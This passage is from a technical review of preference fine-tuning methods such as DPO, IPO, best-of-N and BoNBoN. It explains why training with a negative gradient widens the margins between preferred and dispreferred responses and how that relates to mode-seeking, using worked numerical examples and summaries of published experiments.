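When Tajwar and colleagues shortened the response to a single token, the order reversed and best-of-N beat IPO on R2. They suggest that supervised methods do well enough when there are so few possible responses. The calculation supports this. The best of ten single tokens has an average reward of about 0.9 on R2, so a model that copies it has little room to improve.

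The methods with a negative gradient also moved further from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. On R1 this is partly because any model that scores well must differ a lot from the reference. IPO also achieved more reward on R1 for a given KL divergence. But this task favours methods that extrapolate, because the reward is exact everywhere and moving into regions with little data does no harm. With human labels or a learned reward model, the pattern in the data might not continue that far.

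### Three tasks about length

Tajwar and colleagues then moved to language models, with artificial preferences about response length. In the Min Length task, the shorter response in each pair is preferred, so the ideal response is empty. In Mode Length, the preferred response is the one whose length is closer to 203, the dataset average. In Skew Length, the shorter response is again preferred, but they cut 95% of the responses to lengths drawn from an exponential distribution and left the other 5% as the reference model wrote them. The dataset then contains many short responses that the reference model would rarely produce.

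DPO outperformed both Pref-FT and offline RWR on Min Length and Skew Length, and the three performed about equally on Mode Length. This comparison is again plotted only as curves, but a separate table gives DPO's final lengths. On Min Length, its responses shrank to an average length of 1.0 after 1.3 hours on one GPU. On Skew Length, they levelled off at 11.8 after 0.12 hours, with a reported error of 14.0, so the final length is very uncertain. RWR trained on fresh samples from the model still averaged 65.5 on Min Length, with an error of 36.7.

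In Min Length, as in R1, the best response is far from anything Pref-FT can copy. Pref-FT learns to write like the shorter of two ordinary responses, while DPO learns that shorter is better and ends up producing nearly empty text. Skew Length is the fairer test because the data contain plenty of short responses to imitate, and DPO still did better. The tie on Mode Length is weaker evidence about the methods because the reference model already writes responses of about the right length, which left little to improve.

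### AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback

For a more realistic test, Tajwar and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences. Their reference model, the small open model Pythia-1.4B, generated two responses to each prompt. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to pick the better one. In a second experiment, they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from several stronger models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They started from a checkpoint that already had supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 responses, and their gold reward model was UltraRM, built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

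In both experiments, DPO improved the gold reward over the reference model more than Pref-FT did. The paper calls the difference on UltraFeedback "much larger", but it plots the gains without giving figures for either dataset. DPO also widened the margin more, as expected from its loss.

These results have some weaknesses as a comparison of losses. The appendix lists 20 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO but only four learning rates for Pref-FT, so DPO had more chances of getting a good setting. The gold reward is also a model's score, and Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that preference labels usually favour longer responses. They use this to argue that real tasks are more like R1 than R2, since the most rewarded responses are longer than the reference model's usual ones. But it also means that some of DPO's gain could come from length rather than from better answers.

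Tajwar and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Sharma and colleagues, whose results fit the condition that Tajwar's group proposes. The study compared contrastive and supervised fine-tuning on responses written by language models. The methods performed similarly when the same AI model wrote the responses and supplied the preferences, which meant that the favoured responses were already common in the data.

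### Training on the best and the worst of N

Best-of-N fine-tuning has a better target than its results so far might suggest. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out what a model would be like if it imitated best-of-N sampling perfectly. Let $Q(y)$ be the share of the reference model's responses with a reward no higher than that of $y$. With $n$ samples, the best-of-N distribution is then

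$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = n \, Q(y)^{n-1} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $n = 8$, best-of-$n$ sampling makes the best response 8 times as likely and a response of median quality one-sixteenth as likely. Gui and colleagues show that the resulting distribution beats the reference model in $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, or 89% for $n = 8$. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2. No other distribution at the same KL divergence can have a win rate more than one percentage point higher.

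However, a high win rate doesn't require a high reward. In the R1 bandit, the best of ten responses would beat a fresh reference response about 91% of the time but score below 0.2 on average. On AlpacaFarm, Pref-FT is best-of-N with $n = 2$, because each prompt has two samples from the reference model. By the same formula, it would win only two thirds of comparisons with the reference model even if it imitated the preferred responses perfectly.

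Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the best of eight responses and found that it improved only marginally over the reference model, falling well short of the best-of-eight target. They attribute this to data inefficiency, since the method would reach the right solution with infinite data, but the model learns little from each winning response. Supervised training can therefore underperform either because the responses it imitates are poor, as in the R1 bandit, or because the model doesn't get close to a good target, as here.

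Their alternative also uses the worst of the $n$ responses. Under the ideal distribution, a response's log-ratio to the reference model is $\log n + (n-1)\log Q(y)$. The difference $h$ between the log-ratios of the best and worst samples is therefore $(n-1)\big(\log Q(y_{\text{best}}) - \log Q(y_{\text{worst}})\big)$. If rewards are continuous, its average is

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

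For $n = 8$ this is about 18.15. Gui and colleagues use that number as the target in the IPO loss, which trains the model toward the best-of-N distribution without tuning the regularization strength. They found this much more data-efficient than supervised training on the winners. But the loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so the model can satisfy it by making both less likely. In their experiments, the freed probability tended to go to very long responses.

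The method they recommend, BoNBoN, adds the two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BoNBoN}} = \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss on the best response. They set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which makes the two terms contribute about equally. Both terms have the same target distribution, so the supervised term doesn't pull the model back towards the reference. It keeps the best response likely while the IPO term separates it from the worst.

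The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8B, with about 107,000 single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and about 93,000 summarisation examples. The baselines were DPO and IPO, each trained with several values of $\beta$ on either the original response pairs or the best and worst of eight samples. BoNBoN had the best trade-off between win rate and drift on both tasks and did much better than either of its components alone. Most of the comparison is in plots. In one set of dialogue examples, BoNBoN, DPO and IPO models all had win rates of around 85%, close to the theoretical 89%. DPO and IPO reached comparable win rates only with large side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length.

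Adding the worst response turned a marginal gain into a large one, which supports Tajwar and colleagues' main point. But Gui and colleagues also found large differences in length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. This suggests that a model can be close to the reference by Tajwar and colleagues' measure of drift and still write noticeably different answers.

The experiment is an imperfect test of the supervised method, though. The appendix gives a single learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and a higher one might have helped the model imitate the winners. The same reward model also ranked the training responses and judged the results, which avoids label noise but leaves open whether people would have agreed with its judgments.

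### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In several more recent experiments, which use stronger models, the supervised method does worse than one might expect from the quality of its data. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes an experiment in which the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode and the dispreferred ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered the model's score on every evaluation, while DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and coding.

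Since the preferred responses were the same in both runs, their quality alone can't explain DPO's gain. The contrast with the weaker model's responses seems to have provided information that the preferred responses alone did not. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, the version with DPO was still ahead of the version without it, though the two were close on some evaluations, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

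In other recent work, the two kinds of training complement each other. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested whether DPO could replace a preceding stage of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is supervised training on the model's own answers after filtering out the bad ones. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 31.0% to 37.1% with DPO alone, and to 42.8%, about twice the gain, with the supervised stage first. The number of preference pairs differed by only 7%, so a shortage of pairs doesn't explain the result. A 27-billion-parameter model went from 79.0% to 78.8% with DPO alone, and to 79.6% with the supervised stage first. This ablation shows that a negative gradient can be a poor substitute for supervised training on filtered answers, but it doesn't rank the two methods against each other.

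In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), reinforcement learning with GRPO, which centres rewards within a group of answers, beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points. Repeating the fine-tuning on fresh samples closed only 3.2 points of that gap.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that DPO did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning in an exploratory test of how reliably models follow instructions. The dispreferred responses came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When none of its responses to a prompt failed the criteria, the experimenters used the longest one, so DPO pushed down some acceptable responses. The paper draws no conclusion about best practice, and the result is weak evidence against the negative gradient in general. It does illustrate the risk of choosing dispreferred responses badly, which Pref-FT avoids because it doesn't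 train on them.

The clearest counterexample comes from code completion. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill a gap in existing code without inventing things such as nonexistent functions. It compared supervised training on the preferred completions with DPO and with ORPO, a loss that adds a push against the dispreferred response to supervised training and uses no reference model. Supervised training and ORPO scored within one point of each other on exact match in the hallucination benchmarks, while DPO collapsed on the same pairs.

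The paper gives two reasons. The preferred completions came from a dataset already selected for difficult cases, so they contained most of what the model could learn by comparing them with the dispreferred ones. The model also has to stop where the gap ends, whereas DPO can favour any completion that differs from the dispreferred one, including one that runs on too long. Gui and colleagues saw the same drift towards length in dialogue, where a longer answer can still win a comparison. In code completion, the extra length makes the answer wrong. ORPO also makes the dispreferred completion less likely and didn't collapse, so the downward push can't be the whole cause, though it added no measurable benefit to good supervised data on this task.

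## Why does the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses widen?

Training should widen the margin between the preferred and dispreferred responses, because a preference loss falls as that margin grows. Both raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the dispreferred response's probability contribute. For a single training step, the gradients of the two log-probabilities show how much the downward push adds to the margin and how it affects the preferred response.

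### The effect of one step

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. A step in the common form moves the parameters by $\eta\,(c_1 g_w - c_2 g_l)$. If the step is small, each log-probability changes by about the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(c_1 \|g_w\|^2 - c_2\, g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

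$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(c_1\, g_w \cdot g_l - c_2 \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive if a step that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and finds it in margin-based losses generally. Subtracting the second line from the first and keeping only the terms with $c_2$ gives the contribution of the negative gradient:

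$$\text{to the margin:} \quad \eta\, c_2\,\big(\|g_l\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\text{to the preferred response:} \quad -\eta\, c_2\; g_w \cdot g_l$$

The downward push narrows the margin only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and $g_w$ to be longer. It raises the preferred response's probability only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is negative. So the push nearly always widens the margin, but it often makes the preferred response less likely too.

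In DPO, and in IPO before it reaches its target, the two weights are equal. With $c$ for their common value, the whole change in the margin is then

$$\eta\, c\, \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

which can't be negative. A small step on one pair therefore never narrows that pair's margin, even if both responses become less likely. Suppose that $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.5$. In units of $\eta c$, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the dispreferred one's by −2.5, so the margin grows by 2.

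Tajwar and colleagues prove a more abstract result: for any model, there is some dispreferred response for which the margin grows at least as much with a negative gradient as without one. If the model generates the dispreferred response, $g_l$ averages to zero, and so does $g_w \cdot g_l$. The average of $\|g_l\|^2$ is positive, so at least one response has $\|g_l\|^2$ above $g_w \cdot g_l$. One line of the printed proof has $c_1$ where $c_2$ belongs, but correcting this doesn't affect the argument. The guarantee is fairly weak because it concerns a well-chosen response, and because the proof compares the two updates from the same parameters, whereas two real training runs have different parameters after the first step.

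Making random samples from the model less likely widens the margin, but on average it has no first-order effect on the preferred response's probability. Dispreferred responses, however, aren't random samples, because a judge has selected them for being worse.

All of this concerns a single pair. In a batch, the other pairs change the same parameters, and each can widen or narrow this pair's margin. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared training on one pair with training on a whole dataset. After one DPO step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, the dispreferred one became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. After one step on the whole dataset, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

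### A worked example

In the example with four responses at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the logits are the parameters, so the inner products depend only on the probabilities:

$$\|g_l\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l = 1 - p_l + p_w, \qquad -\,g_w \cdot g_l = p_w + p_l - \sum_k p_k^2$$

The expression for the margin is always positive, while the expression for the preferred response can be positive or negative. The margin expression is exact for a step of any size because the margin here is the difference between two logits.

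Suppose the preferred response is B, which has a probability of 0.25. The table compares one supervised step on B with one paired step that also pushes down the dispreferred response. Both use a step size of 1 and weights of 1.

| Dispreferred response | Update | B after the step | Dispreferred response after the step | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (0.05) | supervised | 0.53 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 2.41 |
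| D (0.05) | paired | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 3.61 |
| A (0.60) | supervised | 0.53 | 0.33 | −0.88 | 0.47 |
| A (0.60) | paired | 0.65 | 0.21 | −0.88 | 1.12 |

Pushing down D adds more to the margin than pushing down A does (1.20 versus 0.65), even though it leaves B less likely than supervised training alone would. Pushing down A leaves B with a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.53.

The gap widens because of the squeezing effect. When training makes D less likely, most of the gain in probability goes to A, which ends at 0.43 instead of 0.33. When training makes A less likely, B gains the most, as the most likely of the remaining responses.

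However, the paired step doesn't squeeze the responses outside the pair, because the upward push on B lowers each of their logits by exactly as much as the downward push raises it. When D is dispreferred, A and C keep their ratio of six to one. The cancellation is less complete in a language model, since the two responses usually contain different tokens in different contexts.

### Measured margins

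Tajwar and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses on held-out pairs during training in the Min Length and Skew Length tasks and on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. The margin between them grew under DPO in all four settings, while under Pref-FT it mostly settled near zero. They show these results only as curves. The caption defines the margin as a plain difference of log-probabilities, but a value near zero would be odd for Min Length, where the preferred response is shorter and so usually has a higher total log-probability. The curves may show a normalised difference instead.

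Training only on preferred responses can fail to separate them from dispreferred ones because it can make both more likely. Pref-FT, which trains this way, raised the log-probability of both on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. With $c_2 = 0$, the formula for the change in the dispreferred response's log-probability reduces to $\eta\, c_1\, g_w \cdot g_l$, so the joint rise suggests that the inner product is usually positive. If it is nearly as large as $\|g_w\|^2$, the margin hardly moves. The log-probabilities were measured on held-out pairs, so this evidence concerns gradients from different prompts. Most of what Pref-FT learns is presumably common to both responses, such as their topic and style. A paired update follows $g_w - g_l$, so it largely cancels these common parts.

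DPO's margin grew in different ways across these experiments, and the margin alone wouldn't distinguish them. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, both responses became less likely, and the dispreferred one fell further. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a DPO run in which the likelihood of the preferred response rises slowly and then declines, while that of the dispreferred response falls throughout.

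### What stops the growth

Let $h$ again be the margin minus the reference model's margin. If every label for a pair agrees, the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, keeps falling as $h$ grows. If judges disagree, the average loss has its minimum at a finite $h$. When 80% of them favour the same response, that minimum is where $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.8$, or $h \approx 14$ for $\beta = 0.1$.

Azar and colleagues point out that a finite dataset can hide disagreement between judges. A pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Even with three independent labels per pair, a response that 80% of judges favour would win all three about half the time. DPO would then treat the preference as certain and have no finite optimum.

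A larger $\beta$ doesn't remove the problem. Azar and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which is always preferred. DPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 1 whatever the regularisation strength $\tau$, while IPO's gives it a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is about 0.99 for $\tau = 0.1$, 0.62 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.51 for $\tau = 10$. They also trained a small softmax model on three responses for 18,000 steps. When the data ranked all three consistently, DPO converged to always giving the top one for every value of $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as $\tau$ increased.

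With language models, the opposite case is probably more common, where a response never wins in the dataset and so has an optimal probability of zero under DPO. There are so many possible responses that most in a dataset appear only once, and half of those lose their only comparison.

DPO's weight shrinks as $h$ grows, which makes the infinite optimum less important in practice. In the four-response setting, each paired step raises $h$ by $2\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a step size of 1, $h$ reaches 10 after about 140 steps, 20 after about 420, 50 after about 7,600 and 100 after more than a million. The final margin therefore depends largely on the learning rate and on when developers stop training.

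The weight can also shrink too early, because it depends on $h$, which measures progress from the reference model, not on whether the model now ranks the pair correctly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) calls this a weak-gradient problem. Suppose the reference model's margin is −50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight has fallen to about 1% of its starting value by the time the two responses are equally likely. DPO may therefore almost stop correcting a pair that started out badly wrong, even though it keeps pushing apart the responses in pairs the model already ranks correctly.

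Each pair's weight changes at its own rate, so different pairs drive the widening at different points in training. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scored 4,134 pairs of mathematical solutions at three points in training, giving high scores to pairs that still had a strong gradient and where the loss had little curvature. The rank correlation between the early and late scores was below 0.5. The paper used a related loss rather than DPO, but its gradient fades in the same way once the model is confident and correct. In the paper's benchmarks, training on only the high-scoring pairs did better than training on all of them, which suggests that widening every margin further is not very useful.

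IPO widens the gap only up to a target, which is the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this amplifies the signal from pairs whose true rewards are close and dampens it for pairs with an obvious winner. The size of the final gap under IPO is therefore a poor measure of how much better the preferred response is.

The hinge in SLiC-HF depends on the current model's margin and doesn't use the earlier model. With $\delta = 1$, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it wouldn't push B and D apart, since their margin is already 1.61. It would push B and A apart for one step of the size used above, which would bring their margin to 1.12. IPO with a target of 10 would move the same two margins toward 11.6 and 9.1, and DPO would keep widening both. A margin can still change after the hinge stops pushing on it, because the supervised term and other pairs still move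 the parameters.

### Does the dispreferred response fall faster than the preferred one rises?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argue that it does, and that this is why DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses better than it teaches it to produce good ones. They write the loss in terms of two ratios, $x_1 = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ and $x_2 = \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$:

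$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}$$

Differentiating with respect to each ratio and dividing gives

$$\left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial x_1} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial x_2} \right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

As training raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, this quotient falls below 1 and approaches zero. The loss is then much steeper in $x_2$ than in $x_1$, so Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO mostly lowers the probability of the dispreferred response and does little to raise that of the preferred one. They also use the uneven slopes to explain why DPO depends so much on good supervised fine-tuning beforehand, since the starting probabilities determine where on the loss surface training begins.

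The derivatives are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because training adjusts the model's parameters rather than $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly. Changing the parameters affects an unlikely response's probability much less, in absolute terms, than a likely one's. The asymmetry disappears when the slopes are taken with respect to $\log x_1$ and $\log x_2$. These slopes are equal in size, which is equivalent to $c_1 = c_2$ for DPO.

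The four-response example shows that the raw slopes can be misleading. After the paired step on B and D, $x_1$ is 1.94 and $x_2$ is 0.26, so the loss is about 7.4 times as steep in $x_2$. But a second step of the same strength raises $x_1$ by 0.95 and lowers $x_2$ by only 0.21.

*3D-Properties* (2024) reaches a compatible result by differentiating the loss with respect to the dispreferred response's probability. This derivative becomes extremely large as the probability approaches zero. The derivative with respect to the token logits doesn't, because the softmax contributes a factor of the probability that cancels this growth.

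Feng and colleagues leave experiments to future work, but their claim matches much of what others have measured if we read it as a statement about log-probabilities. In the example, the paired step lowers D's log-probability by 1.34 and raises B's by 0.66. B can gain at most 1.39 before its probability reaches 1, while D can fall without limit, so if training adds 10 to the margin, at least 8.6 of it must come from D. A long response with a log-probability of −100 is far below that limit, so in language models the inner product between the two gradients is likely to matter more than the limit.

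### Why a wide margin isn't proof of a better model

In Tajwar and colleagues' comparisons on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO had both the wider margin and the higher reward. The margin takes little compute to monitor, but it isn't a reliable measure of quality, because it is only a ratio between two probabilities and doesn't determine what the model writes.

After the paired step, B and D have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.013. If both were a hundred times smaller, the margin would still be 3.61, but the model would give some other response more than 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove this in general for DPO. If a model minimises the loss, the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a given prompt can be multiplied by a common factor, and the remaining probability distributed over other responses in any way, without changing the loss. In real training, the starting point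 and the shared parameters determine which of these solutions the model ends up near.

IPO's finite target doesn't solve this. Azar and colleagues say that IPO always regularises the model towards the reference, and they prove that its optimum is unique, but the proof assumes that the data cover every response the reference model can give. Their appendix gives a counterexample with three possible responses, only two of which appear in the data. The loss determines the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but not the probability of the third.

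The margin of a long response is also a sum over many tokens, and a few of them can account for most of it. Lowering the probability of a single token in the dispreferred response from 0.5 to 0.001 adds 6.2 to the margin. That token might be part of a factual error or just an unusual opening phrase. If a pair is mislabeled, a wider margin means the model has learned the mistake more thoroughly.

When Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC-HF directly on human comparisons of summaries that other models had written, the loss fell as expected, but the model's own summaries kept getting longer. Training on pairs of the model's own samples converged reliably. They suspect the direct version failed to converge because the other models' summaries were too unlike the model's own. Direct training could still produce a good model, with a win rate of 83% against human-written summaries, compared with 86%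 for the best version trained on its own samples. But to find it, they had to use a separate ranking model to judge the summaries from each checkpoint.

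## Why might a negative gradient make training converge faster?

Methods with a negative gradient often improve in fewer steps, as IPO did in the bandit task. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to how each method distributes probability over good responses. They call supervised methods mode-covering because they push up the probability of all the good responses at once. On-policy and contrastive methods are mode-seeking, meaning they concentrate probability on some of the good responses, which can take fewer steps. The argument is based on the difference between the two directions of the KL divergence. It applies fairly well to reinforcement learning, but its connection to DPO is looser.

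### Which divergence does each method minimise?

Let $p$ be the distribution of the model in training and $q$ the target distribution. The forward and reverse KL divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The forward divergence is large if the model gives low probability to something the target makes likely, and the reverse divergence is large if it gives high probability to something the target makes unlikely.

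Offline best-of-N and RWR both maximise a weighted log-likelihood of responses from the reference model. With a weight $F(x, y) \geq 0$, the loss for a prompt is

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, F(x, y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = Z_F(x)\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\tilde\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}} F / Z_F$ is the reweighted reference distribution, $Z_F$ makes it sum to one, and $H$ is its entropy. Neither $Z_F$ nor $H$ depends on the model's parameters, so training minimises the forward KL divergence to $\tilde\pi$. For RWR, $F = \exp(r/T)$, and when $T = \beta$, $\tilde\pi$ is the optimum $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective. For best-of-N, $\tilde\pi$ is the best-of-N distribution.

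For reinforcement learning, one can substitute the expression for the reward that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. The KL-penalised goal for a prompt then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is constant, so maximising this objective minimises the reverse KL divergence to $\pi^*$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same division between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

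Tajwar and colleagues also classify on-policy RWR and on-policy best-of-N as mode-seeking, so by their classification a method can be mode-seeking without a negative gradient. However, their proof assumes that these methods optimise the same KL-penalised objective, whereas a step of on-policy RWR on fresh samples is a REINFORCE step with $\exp(r/T)$ as the reward and no KL penalty.

### One step towards the same target

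To compare the two divergences, Tajwar and colleagues give each response its own logit and take one gradient step of size $\eta$. Up to a constant that is the same for every response, the log-probabilities change by

$$\text{forward:} \quad \eta\,\big(q - p\big)$$

$$\text{reverse:} \quad \eta\, p \left(\log \frac{q}{p} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right)$$

The forward update depends only on how far a response's probability is from its target. The reverse update multiplies the response's current probability by a centred score. In reinforcement learning, this centred score is the response's reward after subtracting the KL penalty, minus the model's average for the same quantity, all divided by $\beta$.

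Suppose that the first of three responses is bad and the other two are equally good. With $\eta = 1$, the updates are:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability $p$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target probability $q$ | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Forward update | −0.40 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Reverse update | −0.54 | +0.28 | +0.27 |
| Probability after forward step | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
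| Probability after reverse step | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The reverse step lowers the probability of the bad response faster. It also raises the probability of response 2 slightly more than that of response 3, although response 2 is already more likely and response 3 is further from its target.

Part of this difference comes from the scale of the updates. If we raise the forward learning rate by 36%, the forward step lowers response 1 by just as much, with updates of −0.54, +0.20 and +0.34. Only the reverse divergence still favors response 2. So a comparison at equal learning rates overstates the advantage that would remain after tuning.

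The reverse update can be much stronger when a response's target probability is close to zero. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training a model to imitate other models on its own outputs, notes that the forward gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 in size, while the reverse gradient can grow without limit as the target probability approaches zero. If response 1 had a target of 0.0001 and the other two shared the rest, its forward update would be −0.50 and its reverse update −2.30.

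But the reverse update is slow when good responses are rare, because each response's update is multiplied by its current probability $p$. Starting from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) with the original target, the forward updates are −0.88, +0.44 and +0.44, while the reverse updates are only −0.12, +0.06 and +0.06. This fits poorly with the explanation, since the negative gradient helped most in tasks where the reference model rarely gave good responses. However, the calculation assumes exact averages. A real supervised method can't raise the probability of a response that never appears in its data, no matter how large the forward update would be.

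### The three cases in the theorem

Tajwar and colleagues' Theorem 6.5 compares how much each divergence changes the ratio between two responses' probabilities in a single step.

In the first case, the two responses are equally likely now but have different targets. The reverse step separates them more if their current probability is above a threshold. In the proof, this threshold is $(q_1 - q_2)/(\log q_1 - \log q_2)$, which lies between the two targets. For targets of 0.4 and 0.1, it is about 0.22. If both responses now have a probability of 0.3, the reverse step changes the log of their ratio by 0.42 and the forward step by 0.30. If both have a probability of 0.05, the changes are 0.07 and 0.30, so the forward step separates them more.

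In the second case, two responses have the same target and are both well below it, but one is currently more likely. Compared with the forward step, the reverse step favours the more likely response. For example, the forward step narrows the log-probability gap between responses 2 and 3 in the table, while the reverse step slightly widens it.

If both responses are instead far above a shared target, the reverse step lowers the more likely one more, relative to the other, than the forward step does. For example, if the two responses have current probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and a shared target of 0.05, and a third response has the remaining probability, the reverse updates are −0.42 and −0.23, compared with −0.35 and −0.25 for the forward step.

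These results concern intermediate training steps. With a separate logit for every response, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, $p = q$. Near this optimum, $\log(q/p)$ is approximately $(q - p)/p$ and the KL term in the reverse update is negligible, so the two updates are approximately equal. Any speed advantage must therefore come earlier. Tajwar and colleagues argue that this earlier part of training is the relevant one because, to avoid overfitting, developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum.

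The theorem also deals with whole distributions over a few options. A language model has so many possible responses that almost all of them have tiny probabilities, so the condition in the first case is hard to satisfy for complete responses, though easier for single tokens.

### How close is DPO to the reverse divergence?

Tajwar and colleagues state explicitly that training with offline contrastive losses does not minimise the reverse KL divergence. Their proof about the margin doesn't concern modes, and it guarantees only that suitable dispreferred responses exist. They argue that DPO is mode-seeking by relying on the squeezing effect, but the response that gains probability from this effect needn't be a good one.

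In one sense, DPO is itself a forward-KL method. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that minimising its loss is maximum likelihood estimation on the preference labels. Averaged over many labels, this minimises a forward KL divergence between the true and the model-implied chances of winning a comparison. Because the divergence is over labels, it doesn't determine how DPO treats the responses themselves.

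In the three-response example, if the current model is the reference, $\beta = 1$, and the rewards are chosen so that $q$ is the optimum, response 2 beats response 1 in 88% of comparisons, response 3 beats response 1 in 92%, and response 3 beats response 2 in 60%. If the model generates both responses in each pair, the average first DPO step changes the logits of responses 1, 2 and 3 by −0.198, +0.103 and +0.096, respectively. Response 2 gains slightly more than response 3, as it does under the reverse divergence.

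When reward differences are small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and the average DPO step on pairs from the current model is proportional to the reverse-KL step. So the mode-seeking account is a reasonable approximation for on-policy DPO, and for the start of offline training on the reference model's own responses.

The comparison between DPO and minimizing the reverse divergence becomes less accurate as offline training continues. Kim, Bai and colleagues derive a one-step update for DPO that ignores how responses affect each other through shared parameters. A response's implicit reward rises if its true chance of winning is higher than the model implies, and falls if it is lower. The size of the change is proportional to this gap and to how often the response appears in the data. The update for the reverse divergence uses the model's current probability of the response instead of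 that frequency. A dispreferred response that has become very rare under the model would therefore hardly move under the reverse divergence, but offline DPO can keep pushing it down because it is still in the dataset.

### Does the reverse divergence seek modes in language models?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that the usual picture of mode-seeking doesn't necessarily carry over to flexible models, which can reach both peaks of a two-peaked target under either the reverse or the forward divergence. That picture comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If we fit a single bell curve to the same target, minimizing the reverse divergence places the curve on one peak, and minimizing the forward divergence stretches it over both.

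They locate the loss of diversity in the target instead. Under the optimum of the KL-penalised goal, two responses satisfy

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, reportedly a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equally likely responses about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the responses keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, however small $\beta$ is. Even training that solved the problem perfectly would then produce little diversity.

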